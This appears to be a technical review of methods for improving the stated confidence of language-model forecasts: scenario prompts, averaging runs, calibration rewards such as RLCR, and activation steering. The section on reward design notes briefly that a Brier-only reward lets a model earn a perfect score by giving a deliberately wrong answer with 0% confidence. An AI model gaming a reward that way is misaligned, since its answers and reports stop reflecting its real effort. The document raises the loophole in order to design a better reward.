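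The published averages allow a rough check of whether the models had earned their boldness. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which can also be written as

0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

A calibrated forecaster who moves further from 50% should therefore get a better score. The average squared distance from 50% was about 0.036 with the control prompt and 0.053 with step-by-step reasoning. If the forecasts were calibrated with both prompts, step-by-step reasoning should have improved the score by 0.017. It actually improved the score by 0.011 in the main analysis and 0.016 in the simple averages, so most of the extra confidence was justified.

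The scenario prompt does slightly better on the same check. Its average squared distance was 0.040, which should have improved the score by 0.004, and the actual improvement was between 0.007 and 0.012. The scenarios may have made the forecasts slightly better calibrated as well as slightly bolder, but with 100 questions the difference could also be chance.

The forecasts made with Bayesian updating were clearly too bold. Calibrated forecasts that far from 50% would have scored 0.027 better than the control, but these scored 0.025 to 0.030 worse. Prompts can evidently make these models overconfident, but the ordinary instruction to reason step by step did so only slightly, if at all.

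### Prompts that did harm

The Bayesian prompt told the model to start from a prior probability and revise it after each piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. The models may also have counted the same evidence more than once. In the launch example, the June announcement and the advertising booked for June both reflect the firm's plan. If a model raises its forecast for each as if they were unrelated, the forecast will end up too high.

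With the other harmful prompt, the model had to propose five candidate answers, evaluate each, and choose "the most promising" one. Like scenario-based reasoning, this produces several possibilities, but the model then keeps only one instead of weighting them all. Suppose the five candidate forecasts for the launch are 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Giving them equal weight produces 59%, while picking the one with the best argument could produce 95%. A scenario prompt would have the same defect if the model had to pick the most likely case and forecast from that case alone.

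In a second study, the researchers tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined those that had looked best in the first study, and others came from automatic prompt generators or earlier research on forecasting. Again, none significantly improved the forecasts, and the researchers report similar results for the reasoning models.

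The results from combined prompts suggest that the small gains from scenarios in the first study were mostly noise. Scenarios and the premortem had each improved the score by 0.007 or 0.008, but a prompt with both made it 0.004 worse. The best result, an improvement of 0.009, came from a long prompt that asked for a base rate, pros and cons, a premortem, scenarios and a count out of 100 similar cases. That improvement was well within the range of chance, and the experiment can't show which of the five parts was responsible.

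One prompt in the second study significantly worsened the Brier score, by 0.023 in the main analysis, though the simpler analysis found no significant effect after correction. Of the prompts in that study, it is the closest to the arithmetic of the launch procedure. Experienced human forecasters had written it for an earlier project. The model first gives the odds of the event, then thinks of two or three related statements and, for each one, gives new odds assuming it is true. It then settles on overall odds.

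The prompt leaves out an essential step, which is estimating how likely the related statements are. For the launch, a model might give a probability of 95% if approval comes by 10 May and 15% if the factory stops for a month. To turn those numbers into a forecast, the model also needs to estimate how likely early approval and a stoppage are, and how likely the launch is if neither occurs. With this prompt the average forecast was 50%, while the six models' overall averages were nearer 40% to 45%. Perhaps the models mostly generated statements that would make the event more likely, which would raise their forecasts in the same way as the unpacking effect does in people.

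So the failure shows that conditional probabilities can make a forecast worse when the model combines them without calculating the result, but it doesn't refute scenario weighting. Another prompt came closer to a proper calculation by telling the model to break the question into key events, estimate a probability for each and combine them. It scored 0.007 worse than the control, which was not a significant difference.

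### Do models weight good and bad outcomes evenly?

Even a correct formula gives a bad forecast if the model consistently gives the favourable case too much weight. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models with 60 pairs of questions about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. One question in each pair asked for the probability of success, such as passing an exam, and the other, asked separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%.

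For each pair they calculated

skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

If a model puts the chance of passing the exam at 60% and the chance of not passing it at 50%, the skew is 60 − (100 − 50) = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative average skew.

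Those labels are misleading. The formula is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change the result. A model that gives passing 50% and failing 60% also has a skew of +10, although it rates failure as more likely. And a model that always overestimates success by 20 points, but gives failure the remainder, has a skew of zero. The benchmark measures whether a model overstates whichever outcome the question names, not whether it favors good outcomes.

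GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of +13.1, gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure about 56%. Claude Sonnet gave them about 43% and 49%. Because the situations are invented and have no outcomes, the results measure coherence but not calibration, and they can't show which of these averages is too high.

So the weights in the launch procedure depend on how the model is asked for them. Asked separately for the chances of the favourable and adverse cases, most of these models would probably overstate both. As with the unpacked delays, scaling the weights down to total 100% could leave the bias in place. Asking for all three weights in one answer would make them add up to 100%, but could hide a bias toward the favourable case.

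The size and sign of the skew also depend on training. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. A way of asking for weights that works for one model could therefore fail for another.

In some of their other tests, the question stated a base rate. Every model repeated it and the skew disappeared, so giving models a base rate is useful if it is right. Adding one favourable sentence, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of that change was reasonable, because experience does matter to a new company, but it means that a single detail in a scenario can shift a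 forecast a great deal.

Telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, and asking it to correct for this, had less effect. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, but its estimates were still skewed in the same direction.

Recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy, so writing down the parts has much less to correct in them than it did in people. The five models tested made the mistake in at most 10% of cases, far less often than the students Tversky and Kahneman tested. The models did much worse when the evidence became stronger step by step, and their probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of those tests. A model with this fault might give the launch a better chance after a four-week factory stoppage than after a three-week one, and a formula that used those probabilities would carry the mistake into the forecast.

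### Several viewpoints in one answer

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested prompts that ask a model to write the views of people who disagree, rather than describe several futures. One prompt asks for a dialogue in which one character argues for "yes" and another for "no". Another asks for a three-turn debate between two skilled debaters. The Brier score was 0.009 worse with the dialogue and 0.003 better with the debate, but neither difference was significant. With both prompts, the forecasts stayed nearly as close to 50% as with the control.

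Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, compared step-by-step reasoning with a simulated panel of experts. GPT-3.5, a much older model, predicted whether borrowers would repay 10,000 loans from the lending website LendingClub. The prompts described the loan and the borrower, gave average figures for the website, and included a prediction from a conventional machine-learning model. In the panel version, three or four imagined experts shared their reasoning, admitted mistakes and continued until they agreed.

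Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.620. The panel, with either three or four experts, raised it only to 0.627. One expert and a panel also predicted the lenders' returns about equally well, and the machine-learning model did better on both tasks without using GPT-3.5.

The panel overpredicted defaults more than step-by-step reasoning did. Only about 12% of the borrowers defaulted, but GPT-3.5 predicted default for 30% of them with step-by-step reasoning and for 36% with a panel. These yes-or-no predictions don't measure the model's confidence, but they show that adding viewpoints can increase a bias instead of balancing it. Telling the panel to reach agreement may also have removed the benefit of several views, since the final answer no longer reflects any disagreement.

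In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prompted models to disagree, to help people who combine their own forecasts with a model's. Combining forecasts works best when the person and the model don't make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini answer forecasting questions from ForecastBench and predict the sizes of effects in 43 social science experiments. They instructed the models either to reason against the usual view (the contrarian prompt) or to depart from their own first line of reasoning (the self-divergent prompt). The self-divergent prompt is closer to what an adverse case should do.

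| Prompt | Mean squared error, ForecastBench | Mean squared error, experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Contrarian | 0.216 | 0.0351 |
| Self-divergent | 0.461 | 0.0185 |

On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt appears to have cut the error by more than half. However, a forecaster who says 50% every time has an error of 0.25, and the ordinary forecasts did far worse than that. The human forecasts were worse still, at 0.514. Such high errors are very unusual for these questions, and Byun and Wilder don't explain them. They may have selected peculiar questions or miscoded the outcomes. If nearly all the forecasts point in the wrong direction, a prompt that tells the model to disagree will automatically help. The result is therefore little evidence that the prompt would help when forecasts are mostly right.

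The errors on the experiments look more normal, and the prompts ranked differently there. Contrarian reasoning raised the error by 23%, while departing from the first line of reasoning lowered it by 35%. The second result is encouraging for scenario-based reasoning because a different line of thought evidently improved the estimates. But the task was to estimate the size of an effect rather than the probability of an event, and the same prompt slightly raised the error on ForecastBench.

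### Scenario steps in larger forecasting systems

Researchers who build forecasting agents often include scenarios among many other instructions. The prompts in *Forecast-Dojo* contain the scenario instruction mentioned earlier and also list the weighting of scenarios among the calculations that the agent should work out explicitly. The agent can use a Python program for these calculations when it has tools. The weighting instruction is closer to the launch procedure than anything in the prompt comparisons, although it doesn't require a base, an adverse and a favourable case.

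The experiments don't show whether that step helps, because the researchers never ran them without the instruction about scenarios. They tested 12 models on 230 events, first without tools, then with a news search and other tools, and then with a notebook that carried the agent's beliefs from one forecast date to the next.

The results do show that the instruction isn't enough by itself. Without tools, four of the 12 models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who gives every possible outcome the same probability, even though they had also been told that overconfidence would lose them points. Research tools improved the scores of all 12. GPT-5.5's score, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564. These scores add up the errors for all possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as the Brier scores above. Even when halved, the improvement is several times larger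 than any that Schoenegger and colleagues got from changing a prompt.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a forecasting agent in the same environment. They varied the number of forecast dates per event, the notebook, how the reward was calculated and which articles the model read. None of their main comparisons tests a scenario step on its own.

One of their designs would suit such a test, though. To find out whether the trained agent was better at finding evidence or at judging it, they gave the articles each agent had found to different models without tools. On the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's. Someone could likewise give one model a fixed set of articles and change only the instruction about scenarios. Any difference in the forecasts would then come from how the model used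 the evidence, not from which articles it found.

None of these studies compares base, adverse and favourable cases with single-path reasoning on questions whose outcomes are known. The scenario prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested comes closest, but it doesn't include weights for the scenarios. Their step-by-step prompt also doesn't restrict the model to one line of events, so the model could still mention a late approval or a factory fault. A model could describe one future or several with either prompt.

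### When caution makes a forecast worse

A scenario prompt that works as intended lowers confidence by drawing attention to ways the expected outcome might not happen. Whether this improves the forecast depends on how confident the forecaster was before.

Suppose again that a model gives each launch in a group a 95% chance of happening on time, but only 70% do. Its expected Brier score is about 0.27. If writing an adverse case lowers the forecasts to 85%, the score improves to about 0.23.

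A second model gives other launches a 70% chance, and 85% of them happen on time. It is underconfident, and its score is

(0.70 − 0.85)² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.0225 + 0.1275 = 0.15

If the same prompt lowers these forecasts to 60%, the score worsens to 0.0625 + 0.1275 = 0.19. Taking ten points off both models' forecasts therefore improves the first model's score by 0.04 and worsens the second's by the same amount. A study that averaged the two would find no effect, so the near-zero average changes for the scenario prompts could reflect real gains and losses that cancel out.

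The break-even point is easy to calculate. If g is the average overconfidence, and a prompt lowers every stated confidence by s, then

change in Brier score = s² − 2sg

Lowering a model's confidence helps only if the model's overconfidence is more than half the size of the cut. A ten-point cut therefore helps a model that is overconfident by more than five points, but hurts one that is overconfident by less than five.

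On the KalshiBench questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by about 4.5 percentage points and Qwen3 by about 16. Lowering the confidence of every answer by ten points would have made Claude's Brier score about 0.001 worse and Qwen3's about 0.022 better. Overcorrection is a greater danger for an agent that already doubts its own good arguments, like the one in FutureSearch's audit. An adverse case would have given that agent another reason to discount them.

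## What other methods correct a model's stated confidence, and how do they compare?

A scenario prompt may lower a model's confidence whether or not that confidence was too high. The main alternatives are to average many forecasts, which reduces the effect of chance on the result, or to train or adjust the model using questions with known answers.

### Averaging many separate traces

In the launch example, single runs end with either 95% or 20%, but the average of many runs is close to 65%. For several forecasts p of one event, with average m and outcome y,

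average Brier score of the runs = (m − y)² + average of (p − m)²

The last term is the spread of the forecasts. It can't be negative, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the runs do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves this for the Brier score and for a logarithmic score. In the launch example, the spread is 0.135, which accounts for the whole difference between the earlier scores of 0.36 and 0.23.

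Averaging helps less in practice. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the forecasts are independent draws, averaging ten removes nine tenths of the error caused by variation between them, so even a thousand would have improved the score only to about 0.141, because the forecasts share the rest of the error.

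*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that also makes ten forecasts per question. Their median did about as well as their average. Asking a language model to pick the best of the ten hardly helped, with a Brier score of 0.1191 compared with 0.1199 for a forecast chosen at random. The best way of combining them, which scored 0.1125, used an agent that looked for disagreements among the forecasts and searched for facts to settle them, so it also added new evidence.

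The system then moves its combined forecasts away from 50% by multiplying their log odds by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. This improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108, so the combined forecasts had been too cautious. That can happen when several forecasters each arrive at 70% from different evidence, since all the evidence together may justify more than 70%. But the same correction makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%, and it would turn a correct 65% for the launch into about 75%.

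### Ten traces or three scenarios?

A scenario prompt has the model assign a probability to each case, while sampling weights each future by how often it appears in the model's traces. If only 5% of traces mention a factory stoppage, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten traces will mention it. A scenario prompt can include a stoppage case every time. However, sampled traces are generated independently, whereas an adverse case in a single trace depends on the wording of the base case.

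Sampling also takes more compute and requires runs that differ from one another. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that methods using several reasoning paths get much worse when decoding is deterministic. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that one long trace from a reasoning model may already capture some of the uncertainty that would otherwise take several samples to see, so extra runs may add less for these models.

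The two approaches could work together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but helps more when the person reconsiders from a different premise. A forecaster could likewise start each run from a different scenario.

Neither approach fixes an error that every trace shares. If the errors of K forecasts have a correlation of ρ with one another, the forecasts are worth only

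K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8 independent forecasts, and no number of runs is worth more than two.

The GPT-5.1 forecasts seem to contain such shared errors. Averaging cut the inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 76%, but cut the inconsistency among forecasts for several mutually exclusive outcomes by only 21%. The model may have overstated the probability of each named outcome on every run, as people do when an event is split into specific outcomes.

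Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just a wide spread of estimates. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that leading models make closely correlated forecasts, but that the best way to use five samples was still to divide them among four models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

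### Why a model needs a reason to state doubt

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p, whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence. Even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than answering "I don't know."

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence,

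reward = c − (q − c)²

Since the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score alone. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the launch has a 65% chance, answering "yes" with 65% confidence gives an average reward of 0.42. Answering "yes" with 95% confidence gives 0.33, and "no" with 35% confidence gives 0.12.

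The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer can still score higher than an honest attempt, even when correctness is rewarded. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn zero. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, which is small enough for the correctness reward to remove this incentive.

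This reward scores the model's stated confidence directly, whereas the training against premature confidence rewarded how the model's success rate changed over the reasoning trace.

### How much the reward helps

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table also gives results for six other sets of questions, and for prompts that did and didn't ask the model to analyse its uncertainty.

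| Training and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After the model was trained for correctness alone, its accuracy and ECE added up to 1 and its AUROC was 0.50, as we would expect if it stated 100% confidence nearly every time. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the new reward reduced it to 0.09 even without the analysis. A scenario prompt is a different instruction, but it is also meant to elicit doubt from a model whose training may not have rewarded accurate confidence.

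RLCR is not always the best choice. On mathematics, a separate classifier that judged the finished answers matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar questions was still high, at 0.21. On some of these questions, the model gave different answers on different runs, and its confidence in the competing answers added up to more than 100%.

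### Training a model to give several answers

A model that gives one answer can leave out the alternatives even if its confidence is well calibrated. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to consider three answers in one reasoning trace and state its confidence in each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In one medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

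Of these methods, this one is the closest to learned scenario reasoning. The table compares it with a model trained by RLCR to give one answer, which the researchers ran three times to get a set of three answers.

| | Medical diagnoses | Facts with missing evidence | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per set: separate runs → one trace | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| Tokens per set | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |
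| Accuracy of the top answer | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| ECE of the top answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |

The single trace found more correct answers with less than half the tokens, though its top diagnosis was correct less often. Training also mattered. The single-answer model found only 0.49 correct diagnoses per set when it was prompted to list three without being trained to.

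Calibration got much worse on the questions with missing evidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its confidences in its three answers add up to 100%, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The reported calibration error for whole sets, 0.44, suggests that the total wasn't always 100% and averaged at most about 74%, which would still be far too high.

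Three launch scenarios could fail in the same way if they left something out. Unlike the scenario procedure, the trained model doesn't estimate how likely an outcome is in each case and then combine the estimates. The researchers tested it on diagnoses, facts and programs, not on future events.

### What the training should aim at

With CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons. They compare the first number with the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that were right, and the second with whether the specific answer it gave was right.

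For a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the later number had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the researchers' version of RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 78.0% and 78.6%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were 0.022 and 0.029, a difference too small to mean much, especially because the researchers used the same maths problems to choose which stage of training to report. Another method, which stated confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51, so its numbers hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

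Comparing the two numbers also shows how reasoning changes stated confidence. On questions outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence rose by 5.0 points on average when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. This is better than what Welch and colleagues found with token probabilities, which rose about equally for right and wrong answers. But the changes were small, and on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time, its ECE was still 0.296.

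A reward can also fail because the model never tries the right number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning rewards only what a model actually writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it:

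push on a value = probability of writing it × (its expected reward − average reward)

If a model writes "30%" only once in a thousand answers, training pushes it only slightly towards "30%", even when 30% would be exactly right. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples of low confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and score each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The researchers balance the examples across the range of targets and train the model to copy the reasoning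 only from right answers.

Adding this stage improved ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on non-maths questions. CalibSFT alone was less reliable. It reduced ECE on the non-maths questions but also reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

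### Learning from events that really happened

All these training experiments used questions that already had answers. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) of Lightning Rod Labs instead trained the open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast real events from earlier news. Each question asked whether an index of supply problems for a country or product would rise unusually sharply the next month.

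The reward was a logarithmic score for the stated probability. The loophole described above doesn't arise here because the question fixes the event, so the model can't choose an easier one.

The training questions ended in September 2025, and the 452 test questions covered the next four months. A sharp rise occurred in 10.4% of the test questions. The last column shows how many of each model's 46 strongest warnings came true.

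| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Constant base rate from the training data | 0.095 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 4 |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 6 |

Picking 46 questions at random would have produced about five correct warnings, so GPT-5's strongest warnings were no better than chance. Both untrained models also scored worse than always forecasting the base rate would have. Replacing the original model's forecasts with the base rate would have produced about three quarters of the improvement that training did. The remaining quarter came from distinguishing risky months and products from safe ones.

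Training changed the reasoning too, although the prompt stayed the same. Another language model checked the traces for six habits:

| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the index as a random process | 48% | 100% |
| Uses a forecasting rule, such as a continuing trend | 25% | 96% |
| Links news to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
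| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

In one example, the original model gave a sharp rise a 20% chance after a short argument. The trained model calculated 35% if the recent trend continued and 16% if there was no trend, then considered the news and settled on 30%. This resembles scenario reasoning without explicit weights, and it made the model less confident that there would be no sharp rise. Turtel and colleagues don't test whether such reasoning caused the better forecasts. The test covered few months, and problems that spread from one product to another would make the 452 outcomes less independent than they look.

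### Correcting the number inside the model

Retraining may be unnecessary if a model already contains a good estimate of its accuracy, as the probes described earlier suggest. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found two directions in the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one associated with higher accuracy and the other with higher stated confidence. The directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. A change in a model's internal estimate of its accuracy therefore caused almost no movement along the direction linked to stated confidence.

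Their correction first uses a probe to predict, from the model's activations, how often the model will solve the problem. Then, while the model states its confidence, the researchers add the confidence direction to the activations, scaled so that the stated confidence should match the probe's prediction. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

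These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers averaged 50 confidence statements per problem and compared that average with the share of 50 solutions that were right. The probe also produces the corrected number before steering begins, so someone who only wants a better estimate could use that number directly, much like the conformal correction, which adjusts a forecast after the model has made it. Steering is useful mainly if the model itself has to state the number.

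Miao and Ungar also report "reasoning contamination". When one prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. But that prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers recorded the activations before it wrote anything. The result may show an effect of being asked to do two tasks, but it can't show that a reasoning trace corrupted the model's confidence.

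Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other questions it mostly followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right.

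A model trained this way can therefore still be very confident in a mistake it makes every time. Averaging many traces has the same weakness, because agreement doesn't show whether the shared answer is true. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a related limit in models that answer questions about images. When models trained on their own results had to predict which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Predictions based on the average accuracy of other models were right 94% to 98% of the time.

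### The methods side by side

No study has tested all these methods on the same questions, so the figures below can't be used to rank them. Someone who uses a commercial model without access to its parameters can use only the methods in the top two rows, alone or together.

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | Evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario prompt | Extra text | Neglected alternatives | No significant gain on 100 forecasts by older models; full procedure untested | Implausible cases or bad weights |
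| Averaging separate traces | Several runs per question | Chance differences between runs | Brier score 0.152 → 0.142 with ten runs | Errors that all runs share |
| RLCR | Known answers, model parameters, some extra text | No reward for stating doubt | ECE 0.37 → 0.03 | Unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.21 |
| Three answers in one trace | Known answers, model parameters | Missing alternatives | Right diagnoses per set 0.65 → 0.77 | Questions where none of the three is right |
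| CALIBER | Known answers, model parameters, one extra number | Confusion of confidence before and after reasoning | ECE 0.092 → 0.028 for the smaller model | Very hard factual questions |
| CalibSFT before RLCR | Known answers, model parameters, 50 sampled answers per question | Low confidence values that the model never tries | ECE 0.145 → 0.086 on maths | Other questions, where an ECE of 0.18 remains |
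| Foresight Learning | Past news and outcomes, model parameters | Neglected base rates and weak use of news | Brier score 0.143 → 0.079 | Untested outside one kind of event and four months |
| Confidence steering | Known answers, access to activations, a separate run | Mismatch between internal estimate and stated number | ECE 0.351 → 0.033 for Mistral | Questions where the probe is wrong; larger models untested |
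| Training to predict accuracy | Known answers, model parameters | Confidence unrelated to accuracy | Correlation 0.04 → 0.73 | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
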